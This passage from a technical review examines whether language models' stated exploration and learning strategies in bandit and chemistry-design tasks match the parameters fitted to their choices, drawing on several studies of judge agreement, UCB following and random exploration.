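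A conditional rule can be tested only when its condition occurs. Most of the games stayed cooperative, so Anwar and Georgalos could not cleanly separate people who always cooperated from those who would have retaliated. Similarly, "I go back to the other machine if this one gets worse" predicts nothing in a run where the machine never gets worse.

Language models can judge far more traces than people can read. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), two models coded a random 3,194 of 31,949 explanations from repeated games, for instance for whether the player had formed a view of its opponent. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.79. This statistic corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

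κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters when one category dominates. If two judges each call 90% of traces greedy, they will agree on 82% of them even if they assign the labels at random. An observed agreement of 90% then gives a κ of only 0.44.

A high κ still doesn't show that the labels are right, because both judges may make the same mistake, especially if they can both see the final choice. In the Gemini trace described earlier, machine 2 had the better average and the model chose machine 1. A judge who sees the averages and the choice can label the trace exploratory without reading the model's reason. The label then comes from behaviour, as the fitted φ does, so comparing the two only compares behaviour with itself.

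Cutting the last sentence from each trace helps hide the choice from the judge, though earlier sentences often reveal it too. A more informative control is a second judge that sees only the history and the choice. If its labels nearly always match those of the judge that read the trace, the trace added little information. Researchers can also edit the trace so that it ends in the opposite choice. If the judge bases its label on the stated reason, the label should stay the same.

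In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a judge that could see the model's final selections, and they looked for cases where its ratings differed from those selections. In 35% of batches, the judge rated as the model's favourite an option that the model did not select. The judge was therefore not just copying the selections, but Akke and colleagues accept that seeing them may have raised the agreement they found.

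### Translating statements into parameters

A label such as "exploratory" predicts only the sign of a parameter. More precise statements predict a size, though usually only under further assumptions.

**"I explore 20% of the time."** The usual reading is an ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.2, which picks a machine at random in a fifth of all choices. With two machines, half of those random picks land on the better one, so the player takes the worse machine 10% of the time. The softmax rule gives the same probability when

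1 / (1 + exp(β × gap)) = 0.1, so β × gap = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

where the gap is the difference between the two estimated values. The statement might also mean that the model deliberately takes the worse machine 20% of the time. In that case β × gap is ln 4, or about 1.4.

| Gap between the values | β if a fifth of choices are random | β if a fifth of choices go to the worse machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
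| 0.3 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 13.9 |

No single β matches the statement, because an ε-greedy player chooses the worse machine equally often whatever the gap in value between the machines, while a softmax player chooses it more often when the gap is small. A third possible reading is that the model explores for the first fifth of the game and then stops, which β cannot represent.

The model may also be unable to do what it describes. When *Do Language Models Mix?* told models to choose one option with a given probability other than one half, Claude Haiku and Gemini took the more likely option every time, and so did Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 when they reasoned first. Access to a random number generator largely fixed this. Without one, a model that accurately reports a plan to explore in a fifth of its choices might never explore, and its fitted β would be far higher than the table predicts.

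**"I average all past rewards."** A running average after n rewards from a machine follows the rule

Q ← Q + (1/n)(r − Q)

which is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with α = 1/n. The learning rate is 1 for the first reward, 0.5 for the second and 0.05 for the twentieth. A constant α of 0.3 means something quite different. After ten rewards it gives the latest a weight of 30% and the first about 1%, while the average gives each of them 10%. A program that fits a constant α to a player who averages will still return a number, but that number should fall as the run gets longer.

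In the four-armed task, the Kalman filter's gain, which is the weight it gives the newest reward, settles at about 0.55 for a machine chosen round after round. A model that averaged all the rewards equally would give the fiftieth a weight of 0.02. The difference matters because all three sample traces that Zhang and colleagues print compare average rewards.

**"I switch after a loss."** Suppose the current machine has a value of 0.9, the other has 0.4, and a loss counts as 0. After a loss, the current machine's value falls to 0.9(1 − α), where α is the learning rate. A greedy learner switches if this is below 0.4, which requires an α above about 0.56. This threshold falls to about 0.11 if the other machine's value is 0.8 and rises to about 0.89 if it is 0.1.

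For a softmax player, β matters too. With α = 1 and β = 5, the current machine's value drops to 0 and the player switches 88% of the time. To switch 95% of the time in this position, the player needs a β of at least 7.4.

The formula reproduces the full rule, win-stay, lose-shift, when α = 1, β is very high and ρ is slightly negative. The negative ρ is needed because a greedy learner with α = 1 values each machine at its latest reward. A player who follows the rule leaves a machine only after a loss, so the machine left behind is always worth 0. After a loss on the current machine, both are worth 0, and without the negative ρ the learner would be indifferent instead of switching. A model's statement that it switches after every loss therefore gives a prediction about α, β and ρ together.

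**"I tend to stick with the same machine."** In SM-3, the formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted, β multiplies the repetition bonus ρ, so the chance of repeating a choice depends on their product. With four equally valued and equally uncertain machines it is

exp(βρ) / (exp(βρ) + 3)

In their recovery test, which used roughly human values, the estimates were β = 0.171 and ρ = 5.412. These give a 0.46 chance of repeating the last choice, compared with 0.25 for a player with no tendency to repeat. For a player who repeats half the time, βρ is ln 3, or about 1.1, so ρ is 6.4 at this β but only 2.4 if β is 0.45. Two models could therefore accurately report the same repetition rate and have very different values of ρ.

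**"When it's close, I try the one I've played less."** Taken literally, this means always choosing the less familiar machine when the averages are about equal. The human estimates for the two-armed task, β = 0.44 and φ = 1.08, give a graded preference. If the values are equal and the first machine has been played once and the second four times, the chance of choosing the first is 0.67, leaving ρ aside. If the first has never been played and the second has been played once, the chance is 0.97. A positive φ supports the direction of the claim, but a player who followed it literally would choose the less familiar machine much more consistently than these estimates imply.

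### Running the stated rule

Since most statements depend on the gap, the history or several parameters at once, translating them by hand gives only a rough prediction. A sounder procedure is to let the stated rule play the game and see what the fit makes of it:

1. Write the statement as a program that takes a history of choices and rewards and returns a probability for each machine. If the statement has several reasonable readings, write one program for each.
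2. Let each program play the same task as the language model, with the same rewards, number of games and number of choices.
3. Fit the same formula to the program's choices, with the same settings.
4. Compare the resulting parameters with those fitted to the language model's choices. Repeating steps 2 and 3 many times shows how much the estimates vary by chance.

The ε-greedy rule shows why the refitting is necessary. Suppose the gap is 0.5 for half of all choices and 0.1 for the other half. The β that makes the rule's choices most probable is then about 5.9. This is much closer to 4.4, the value for the wide gap alone, than to 22, the value for the narrow gap alone, because choices at the wide gap affect the estimate much more. If the β fitted to the language model's own choices is near 5.9, it agrees with the model's stated strategy, even though translating the rule at either gap alone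 would have predicted a different value.

Refitting also cancels some of the distortions caused by misspecification, because they affect both sets of choices. In the two-armed task, the fit gave UCB a positive ρ although its rule has no bonus for repetition. If a model said it was using UCB and had a similar ρ, the positive sign would not be evidence against that claim.

Programs can also express strategies that the formula has no parameter for. *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) searched for short programs that play a two-armed bandit of 20 trials and scored them by how well they played. Some of the successful programs were partial accumulators, which keep track of only part of the evidence. A model might describe such a rule as counting the wins on each machine and picking the one with more. None of α, β, φ and ρ represents ignoring losses. Because a machine's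 count of wins never falls, a player using this rule would stay with a leading machine through a run of losses, and the fit would probably give it a low α or a positive ρ instead.

The language model may not be the best choice to write the program. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024) describes a model that could not play rock, paper, scissors at random but wrote correct code for doing so. The code did not describe how the model actually played. If a model turns its own vague statement into code, it may similarly fill the gaps with good practice. If two people instead wrote programs separately from the same statement, differences between the programs would at least show what the statement left open.

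In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the programs, but tested them on choices it had not seen. The 72 participants thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. Llama-3.1-70B proposed models of each person's choices as code, once from the choices alone and once from the choices and the transcript. With the transcript, the best program predicted ten held-out choices better on average, and for 59.7% of participants individually. For 69.4% of all participants, it also belonged to a different family of models. Some of that change may come from the search itself, since two searches on the same choices could also end in different families. The better predictions are stronger evidence than the change of family that the transcripts contained information the choices did not.

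### Measuring agreement

The predicted and fitted parameters can match even when a model's description of its strategy disagrees with its choices. A softmax player with a β of 5.9 takes the worse machine about 5% of the time at the wide gap and 36% at the narrow one, while the ε-greedy player takes it 10% of the time at both. The fit can return the same β for both players, so researchers also need to compare individual choices.

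The simplest method is to count how often the model did what its stated rule prescribes. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) did something similar for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, comparing a model's moves with those that well-known strategies would have made against the same opponent. In a bandit task, it is better to give the program the model's actual history before each choice and have it predict only the next one. If the program plays a whole game by itself, one choice that differs from the model's leads to different rewards, and the two histories diverge even if the rule is right.

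A high match rate between a stated strategy and a player's choices can mean very little. Zhang and colleagues report that in the two-armed task, language models chose the machine with the best average so far between 84% and 96% of the time, compared with 89% for people and 91% for UCB. The statement "I always pick the higher average" would match about nine in ten choices from almost any player, including an algorithm built to explore. The useful baseline is how well the same statement matches other players' choices. The most informative choices are those where the stated rule and competing rules prescribe different machines, and a ten-choice game may contain only one.

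Researchers can also measure the probability that the stated rule gives to the model's choices. A rule without randomness gives a probability of zero to any choice that breaks it, so a single slip would rule it out. Researchers usually avoid this by adding a small lapse rate. DeepSeek-V3 chose the better average 90% of the time when thinking out loud. A greedy rule with lapses in 10% of choices gives those choices a typical probability of about 0.72, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. SM-3, with its φ of 2.55, scores almost exactly the same on runs it was not fitted to, so the score alone would not show whether the greedy reasons in DeepSeek's traces were accurate. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the exceptions mostly went to the less familiar machine when the difference in familiarity was large.

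Shuffling gives a baseline for both measures. Researchers pair each trace with a choice from another trial, or each self-report with another model's run, and recalculate the agreement. If the agreement barely falls, the statements are too general to distinguish one trial or model from another. Shuffling reports among runs of one model is a stricter test, because agreement then falls only if the reports reflect differences between runs that began with the same prompt.

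Researchers can correlate the parameter predicted from each model's statement with the one fitted to its choices. This shows whether models that claim to explore more do so, but not whether the predicted values are too high or too low. If every model's statement predicted a φ that was 2 too high, the correlation would still be perfect. This method also needs many models. With ten, the number of combinations of model and reasoning setting that Zhang and colleagues compared, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

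Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a statement helps someone else predict the model. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, and predicts the answer to a similar question, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation brings:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

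If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is one third of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, on subjects such as heart disease and income, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. For a bandit task, the similar question could be the same history with one reward changed. The measure already includes a baseline, because the predictor sees the choice with or without the explanation.

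Yamin and colleagues developed a way to test reported probabilities without assuming a formula for how models choose. They asked models how likely a patient was to have a disease and, separately, what diagnosis they would give. If the reported probability contains everything the model used, also knowing the diagnosis should not improve predictions of who has the disease. It did improve them in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, although the effect was small for the strongest models. A model that both reports and chooses at random would pass this test, so they added a second test, which checks whether decisions shift consistently as the reported probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed the second test. Researchers could apply both tests to a bandit task by asking the model for the probability that machine 1 is better.

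These measures show that a model has special knowledge of itself only if its own report predicts its behaviour better than a report from another source. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models that saw the test items predicted their own behaviour with a correlation of 0.24. The correlation was 0.28 when the question was about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' answers about themselves did at least as well as the model's own. By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanation helped predictors more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even a stronger model. These results may be compatible, because Mayne and colleagues asked models to explain particular answers, while *Strangers to Themselves* asked for general forecasts. If so, a model's own traces could predict its behaviour better than reports from other sources where its self-reports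 do not.

A stricter baseline is a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. *Looking Inward* introduced this comparison and found that models predicted themselves better than the models trained to predict them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated it with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training each on claims about its own behaviour and on claims about the other's, and found no such advantage. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, some researchers attribute the earlier advantage to similarity, since models predict similar models better and every model is most similar to itself. A report from a closely related model, such as another version of the same model, is therefore harder to beat than one from an unrelated model.

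## Checking stated exploration against measured exploration

A stated strategy is easiest to check when the experimenters supply it, because they know which arm it prescribes on every trial. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, told Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight Google model from 2024, to play by the UCB rule. The arms were coloured buttons, and the model played 64 bandits of 50 steps each. At every step, the prompt told it to write down the algorithm, compute a score for each button and choose by those scores. Because the prompt supplied the strategy, a model that fails to follow it might still describe its own habits accurately.

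### Gemma 2 and the UCB rule

The usual UCB score for a button is

score = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of that button. The bonus is infinite for a button with no presses, so a UCB player tries every button once before repeating any.

Schmied and colleagues counted a rationale as correct if the button with the highest score in the model's calculation also had the highest true score. They did not require exact scores because the model was bad at logarithms and square roots. They called a choice "optimal" if that button had the highest score of all, and "greedy" if its score was only the highest among the buttons already tried. The later conference version, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gives this breakdown, in percent:

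| Rationale | Greedy choice | Optimal choice | Other choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 90.3 |
| Incorrect | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

According to the paper's text, 87% of rationales were correct, and when they were, the model chose greedily 58% of the time and optimally 21% of the time. But the six cells add up to 100%, so 58 and 21 are percentages of all steps. Among steps with a correct rationale, the greedy share is 58.1/90.3, or 64%, which matches the figure in the paper's introduction, and the optimal share is 24%. The 87% is also slightly off, since the top row adds up to 90%, but this doesn't change the main result, which is that the model usually identified the right button and then pressed another one.

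The definitions of "greedy" and "optimal" matter more than the denominators. Once a player has tried every button, the best of the tried buttons is the best button overall, so choosing it counts as optimal rather than greedy. A choice can therefore count as greedy only while some button is untried. Since 65% of all choices were greedy, Gemma must have left at least one button untried for at least 65% of the steps. UCB would have tried every button within the first 40% of the steps, even with 20 buttons, the most in any of these experiments.

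One omission can therefore count as a failure many times. A player that tried five of ten buttons and then followed UCB perfectly among those five would make 5 optimal choices and 45 greedy ones. Gemma's main failure may have been not trying new buttons. Getting the rationale right is also easy while buttons remain untried, because the model only has to identify their scores as infinite.

Schmied and colleagues print one of Gemma's replies, from a point when blue had four presses and green had seven. Gemma gave blue a score of 1.17 and green a score of 1.47, but the correct values were 1.58 and 1.62. It gave the other buttons an infinite score and wrote that it would explore them later. It then wrote that green had the highest score, and chose green.

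The model's choice in this reply agrees with the conclusion stated just before it, but that conclusion contradicts the list of scores it was drawn from. The paper presents the reply as a case of knowing the rule without acting on it, yet a judge who read only the conclusion would find that the model did what it said. As in Zhang and colleagues' bandits, the next prompt would not include the plan to explore later, so the model could postpone exploration at every step.

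Gemma also explored too little without the UCB instruction. With ten buttons and 50 steps, the 27B model tried about 65% of the buttons when it reasoned before choosing and about 25% when it didn't. It tried almost 90% when the buttons were labelled with numbers instead of colours. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as UCB, so it could use the evidence once it had explored.

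The smallest version, Gemma 2 2B, showed what Schmied and colleagues call frequency bias. They generated short random histories, repeated the last choice up to 100 times and measured the model's probability of choosing each button next. Even though another button had given better rewards, the 2B model chose the most frequent one 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27B model. This bias would probably raise the fitted ρ. But the repeated button was both the last choice and the most common one, so the test can't show which of the two the model was copying.

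### The same test on 7B models

In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the UCB test with three arms, again in 64 bandits of 50 steps. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a version they had trained to write a plan before searching scientific papers.

| Model | Correct rationale | Correct rationale and right choice | Right choice when the rationale was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
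| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.7% | 5.7% | 41.6% |
| PaperGuide-7B | 16.5% | 8.3% | 50.3% |

These models mostly failed at an earlier point than Gemma. A player who named one of three arms at random would be right a third of the time, so a rate of 13.7% suggests that many rationales contained no usable scores. Even after a correct rationale, Qwen chose the right arm only slightly more often than chance. Wang, Huang and colleagues conclude that their training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. The difference between 42% and 50% gives some support to this, but it comes from only about 440 and 530 steps, many of them from the same games.

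A model may rarely follow UCB because it fails to work out what the rule requires, or because it works this out and chooses something else. Only the trace shows which happened. The models tested were old or small, though, and the experimenters had told them which strategy to describe.

### Models that choose their own strategy

Akke and colleagues studied five much stronger models that chose and explained their own strategies: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models had to find good experiments in seven datasets from chemistry, materials science and protein engineering. In one dataset, each experiment combined a base, a ligand (a molecule that tunes the catalyst), a solvent, a temperature and a concentration, chosen from 4 bases, 12 ligands, 4 solvents, 3 temperatures and 3 concentrations. The model proposed five experiments in each of ten rounds. After each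 round, a program looked up the results and added them to the next prompt.

This is like a bandit with 1,728 arms and only 50 choices. The player can't try most of the arms but can learn about them from others that share a component. To measure exploration, Akke and colleagues fitted a conditional logit, a formula for choices among many options:

P(x) ∝ exp(V μ(x) + U σ(x))

Here μ is the predicted result of experiment x and σ is the uncertainty of that prediction. Both come from a statistical model that the researchers refitted in every round, and each is in units of its own standard deviation. The formula has the same form as SM-2, with V in place of β and U in place of βφ. U/V is therefore comparable to φ, though on a different scale.

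U was strongly negative. In a version of the task without chemistry, where ligands became vehicles and bases became plants, V was about 2.3 and U about −2.8 across the five models, which gives a φ of about −1.2. When two experiments had the same predicted result but differed in uncertainty by one standard deviation, the models were about 16 times less likely to choose the more uncertain one.

A negative value alone would be weak evidence, because Zhang and colleagues' fit returned a φ of −9.98 for UCB in the four-armed task. But Akke and colleagues also fitted their formula to algorithms with known rules. As expected, UCB had one of the highest values of U, and a greedy algorithm had one of the lowest. The reasoning models had even lower values than the greedy algorithm. This ranking barely changed when the researchers varied the settings of the statistical model.

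The traces give a very different impression. A language model judge extracted about seven hypotheses per trace and labelled about 45% as exploiting, 40% as exploring and 15% as avoiding something. Exploration came up in 92% of traces. The prompt probably encouraged this, since it included instructions for the models to describe their strategy and to "maximize discovery potential".

### How exploration can happen and still add little

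Akke and colleagues argue that the models' exploratory statements matched their choices. Of 26,920 exploratory hypotheses, 94% named at least one component value, such as a particular ligand, that appeared in the next batch. In 78%, at least one of these values had no support from an exploitative hypothesis in the same trace, so exploitation alone did not explain why the model proposed it.

The figure of 94% is weaker evidence than it looks, because random choices would often match a hypothesis too. A batch of five random experiments would include a given one of the three temperatures 87% of the time. It would include a given one of the twelve ligands only 35% of the time, but a hypothesis about "bulky ligands" covers several, and at least one of four ligands would also appear 87% of the time. Comparing hypotheses of different kinds is a better test. The models selected about 85% of the values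 they described as ones to exploit, 75% of those to explore and 16% of those to avoid, so their descriptions clearly had some connection with their choices.

These figures concern single values, while an experiment is a combination of five. Suppose a model writes that a ligand is untested and worth exploring, then puts it into the best experiment so far and leaves the base, solvent, temperature and concentration unchanged. This choice matches the stated plan, but the new experiment differs from an earlier one in only one component. A random experiment would differ from any given earlier one in 3.75 components on average.

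To test the connection more strictly, the judge rated how exploratory each trace was, from 0 to 1. Akke and colleagues then compared this rating with three properties of the batch:

- **Novelty** is the share of components in which an experiment differs from the most similar earlier one.
- **Rarity** is high when an experiment uses values that have seldom appeared before.
- **Coverage gain** is the share of all available values that the batch uses for the first time.

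They measured each property relative to random selection and removed the general decline in exploration over the ten rounds. The rating had almost no correlation with novelty or rarity and only a weak positive one with coverage gain.

Novelty is a poor test of whether a model is exploring individual values. Every new experiment must differ from earlier ones in at least one component, so replacing a ligand to learn about it can have the same novelty as adjusting the temperature to improve a good result. Rarity is a better test because an untested ligand should raise it noticeably. Many exploratory remarks in later rounds may have been about new combinations of familiar values, which neither rarity nor the list of hypotheses captures.

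The judge's ratings were also noisy. Three judges agreed fairly well with one another (correlations of 0.71 to 0.84), but the rating correlated only weakly (0.24) with the number of exploratory hypotheses in the same trace. Noise pushes correlations towards zero, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same judge's ratings correlated with all three properties once the models had a tool for estimating uncertainty.

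### Beliefs in words and in choices

The models' words matched their choices much better on which values were good. For each component, the judge read the trace and estimated the probability the model assigned to each value being the best. Akke and colleagues derived a second set of probabilities from how often each value appeared in the batch. The two sets correlated at 0.76 over 13,484 traces.

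This is compatible with the near-zero correlations for exploration, because a model can accurately report which options it thinks are good without accurately reporting how much it explores. If a model praises one ligand and uses it in four of its five experiments, its words match its choices about that ligand, whatever it says about exploring. In the bandit formulas, the 0.76 is evidence about the estimated values Q, while the correlations with novelty and rarity are closer to a test of φ.

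Akke and colleagues used the same probabilities to study how models react to new results. A rational player can't predict which way its beliefs will change next, because it would already have made any change it could foresee. If high probabilities tend to fall at the next update and low ones tend to rise, the player is overreacting to new results. The opposite pattern means it is changing its beliefs too little.

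A second test compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove:

movement = sum of squared changes in the probabilities

uncertainty = 1 − sum of squared probabilities

Suppose there are two ligands. If a player's beliefs go from 50/50 to certainty, its movement is 0.5 and its uncertainty falls by 0.5. If they instead go from 50/50 to 90/10 and back, its movement is 0.64 but it is as uncertain as before. For a rational player, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average.

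Both tests showed overreaction in every round and with every prompt version. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as after later ones. Random errors in the judge's estimates would also look like overreaction, so Akke and colleagues corrected for them. For a simulated rational player, the correction brought both scores close to zero.

The correction does not cover a judge that consistently makes beliefs sound too confident, and there were signs of this. The probabilities derived from batches gave the same result without a judge, but they would make a model that deliberately tested different ligands in each round appear to be changing its mind. The evidence for overreaction is still fairly good. Overreaction would help explain the lack of exploration, since a model could devote most of its later experiments to following up one promising early result.

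### A gap in competence?

Akke and colleagues conclude that the models sincerely intended to explore and tried to, but lacked the skill to find uncertain experiments. Two changes to the set-up were meant to test this.

First, they gave the models a tool that predicted the result of every untested experiment, along with its uncertainty. The models could use it to rank experiments by predicted result alone or by a score that also rewarded uncertainty. With the tool, U rose about halfway to the level of the algorithms that seek out uncertainty, and the models explored more when their traces were more exploratory. This supports the conclusion, because the models acted on their intention to explore more effectively once they had information they couldn't easily work out.

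Then they removed the list of past results from the prompt, so the models could learn from the data only through the tool. U rose further, to about the level of Thompson sampling, and stated intent correlated more strongly with exploration. They had also switched off the tool's option to include or exclude particular values, so they tested the two changes separately on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the version without chemistry, removing the list raised U by 0.4 to 1.3, while switching off the option raised it by less than 0.5. Removing the list was therefore the more important cause.

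Akke and colleagues call this context-stickiness, meaning that models choose experiments close to those already in the prompt. This behavior fits the idea of a competence gap less well than they suggest, because a model with both the tool and the list could look up which experiments were uncertain and still stayed close to earlier ones. A lack of information therefore can't explain that part of the gap.

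In one of the printed traces, for example, the tool had recommended experiments with PPhMe2, an untested ligand, and Qwen3.5 wrote that their uncertainty was high. It had already included two of these experiments in the batch and decided that a third would be too many. It filled the remaining places with experiments using X-Phos, the best ligand so far, and called the batch balanced. The model had correctly identified the uncertain option but chose to explore it less than the tool recommended.

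GPT-5.4 is a clearer case of a model not acting on its stated intentions. The best ligand in one dataset was CgMe-PPh, which is rare in the chemical literature. GPT-5.4 often described it as a possible "high-value exploration target" but then didn't use it. It selected the ligand in 41% of the rounds where it mentioned it, compared with 64% to 95% for three of the other models. It chose the ligand in only 5.6% of its experiments when it saw the real names, but in 48.5% when the names were unrelated to chemistry. GPT-5.4 was evidently able to choose the ligand, so it probably avoided it because it was more familiar with the better-known ones.

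Removing the list also makes the result harder to interpret. Without it, a model selects mainly from rankings that the tool produces, and it can explore by requesting a ranking that rewards uncertainty. Its intention would then match its exploration because an algorithm did the exploring. The result shows that the models can delegate exploration, but not that they can explore on their own without the list.

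A prompt sentence asking the models to consider every candidate, and how each could reduce uncertainty, had almost no effect. Akke and colleagues take this as further evidence for a competence gap, though they acknowledge that one test is not enough. The models already mentioned exploration in 92% of traces, so there was little room for another mild request to make a difference. A stronger test would be to ask the models only for the least predictable experiments, with no reward for good results. If they still chose experiments close to earlier ones, lack of competence would be the natural explanation.

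Limited competence thus seems to account for some of the missing exploration, probably a large part of it. The rest looks more like a preference for options near known good results. The models either explain this preference openly, as Qwen3.5 did, or leave it out of their traces.

### Exploring at random

Directed exploration requires a model to track how uncertain it is about each arm. Random exploration seems easier, since a model that writes "I explore at random 10% of the time" only has to pick another arm occasionally. *Do Language Models Mix?* tests this ability without rewards or uncertainty by asking models to choose between two letters with given probabilities. It uses nine probabilities, from 1% to 99%, and a new conversation for each decision.

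The table gives the results for models that reasoned before choosing. The middle columns count choices of the less likely letter, excluding trials where both were equally likely. The error is the average difference, in percentage points, between the requested and actual frequencies across all nine probabilities.

| Model | Less likely letter, no tool | Less likely letter, with random numbers | Expected | Error, no tool | Error, with random numbers |
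|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 960 | 179 of 960 | 166 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 of 960 | 178 of 960 | 166 | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 960 | 168 of 960 | 166 | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 3,840 | 663 of 3,840 | 666 | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0 of 3,840 | 667 of 3,840 | 666 | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 46 of 3,840 | 667 of 3,840 | 666 | 18.7 | 1.0 |

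A player who always chose the more likely letter, and split evenly when the probabilities were equal, would have an error of 15.4 points, close to the models' error without the tool. With the tool, the models were about as accurate as a truly random player over so few trials. They could therefore interpret the instruction and use a random number, but couldn't produce one themselves.

Qwen3.8's error was 9.1 points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned first. A higher sampling temperature made its immediate answers less extreme, but *Do Language Models Mix?* found no temperature at which any of the three open-weight models matched the requested probabilities.

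Without a random number generator, a model that claims 10% random exploration may therefore never explore at all. If it can see its past choices, as in most bandit prompts, it might instead fill a quota by exploring exactly once in every ten choices, which would match the stated rate but wouldn't be random. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 filled quotas when they had a list of their past choices, while the other four models still chose the more likely letter nearly every time. Random exploration at this rate produces exactly one exploratory choice in a block of ten only 39% of the time, and none 35% of the time. Counting exploratory choices per block would therefore distinguish a quota from random exploration, but β could be the same for both because it doesn't depend on when those choices occur.

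A low β is not good evidence of randomness either. In a version of matching pennies where the payoffs favoured neither action, Gemma 4 chose each action half the time, but only because it chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies and the researcher listed each action first equally often. This fixed habit would have looked like pure noise under a formula that ignored the order. To check whether a model really explores at random, researchers can send it exactly the same history many times and count how often its choice changes.

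### Three failures behind a missing φ or β

A model's output may describe exploration even when its φ is near zero or its β implies no random exploration. There are at least three possible reasons for this mismatch, and the parameters alone can't distinguish them.

A model may not choose the option its trace recommends, so researchers need to compare the two. GPT-5.4's treatment of CgMe-PPh comes close to this failure, though calling something a possible target is weaker than deciding to test it. Gemma 2 is a less clear example than the phrase "knowing-doing gap" suggests, because its printed conclusion matched its choice. Researchers therefore also have to check whether the conclusion follows from the reasoning before it.

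The model may explore as it said it would, but do it badly. A model that adds an untested ligand to a familiar experiment is exploring, but it learns little about the many other combinations. One test is to give the model estimates of uncertainty and see whether its choices change. Another is to refit φ with uncertainty defined as the model describes it, for instance by how often it has used each ligand. If φ is negative under the researchers' definition and positive under the model's, the model has described its rule correctly, but the rule is a poor way to explore.

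Alternatively, the model may be unable to produce the randomness it described. Giving it a random number generator tests this directly, provided the model uses it. In matching pennies, Gemma 4 requested random numbers in 98% of decisions when the payoffs favoured neither action, but in only 7% when one prize was larger. The generator was available in both cases, so inability doesn't explain the model's failure to choose at random in the second.

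## Checking learning rates and rules for staying or switching

A model may also write about how it reacts to results, for instance that one loss is not enough to make it leave a planet. Such a statement concerns α and ρ rather than φ. Two studies by the same three researchers report fitted values for comparison, but both allowed only one-letter answers, so they include no statements about strategy. Their estimates also have several possible explanations, and traces could help distinguish between them.

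### The upper limit on β

Wang and colleagues fitted the Rescorla-Wagner and softmax rules to the models' choices in their space-explorer game. They estimated α at 0.09 to 0.22 when both planets gave rewards a quarter of the time, and at 0.17 to 0.33 when one planet gave rewards three quarters of the time. They capped β at 5, and it was above 4.98 in every condition except Gemini-2.5 at the highest sampling temperature with unequal reward rates, where it was 0.93.

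Wang and colleagues conclude that the models really did choose almost deterministically and that the limit did not distort the estimates. A rough calculation suggests otherwise, at least for the equal planets. If a win counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the value of a planet that pays a quarter of the time stays around 0.25, and the other planet's value can't fall below 0. The gap between them is therefore about 0.25 at most. With β at 5, the formula gives

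P(stay) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.25)) ≈ 0.78

so a model should switch planets at least 22% of the time, and more often just after a loss. In the least random setting, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after only 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. A rate of 3% would need a β of about 14.

The limit matters less when one planet is clearly better. The gap between the planets is then about 0.75, and a β of 5 predicts switching after roughly 6% of losses. In the same setting, DeepSeek actually switched after 2% of losses, Gemini-2.5 after 1% and GPT-4.1 after 10%.

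A limit on β can also affect the estimate of α. If β can't rise any further, the fit can only account for a model staying with a planet through a series of losses by lowering α, so that each loss reduces the planet's value only slightly. The low α for equal planets may therefore be partly a side effect of the limit. The estimates of α were very consistent across settings, but a limit that applies in every setting could produce consistent errors.

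Wang and colleagues suggest adding perseveration or occasional lapses to the formula to find out whether the high β is real or a sign of misspecification. Until someone does this, the fitted β would be consistent with a model writing either "I choose almost deterministically" or "I tend to stay where I am".

### When the better planet changes

*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) uses a game in which the odds change unannounced, though models are told in the prompt that the better planet may change several times. Planet E wins 80% of the time and planet V 20%, or the reverse, or both win half the time. The odds change once the model has chosen the target planet, normally the better one, in seven of its last ten choices, or after 16 trials at the latest. The three sets of odds come in a set order on the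 fixed schedule, while each new set is picked at random on the random schedule. Each model played 200 runs of 250 trials per schedule.

Lose-shift is the share of losses after which the player switches. Perseveration is how many trials the player keeps choosing the previously better planet after a change. The formula has separate learning rates for gains and losses.

| Player | Schedule | Lose-shift | Perseveration | α for gains | α for losses | β |
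|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | fixed | 0.035 | 19.6 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 3.3 |
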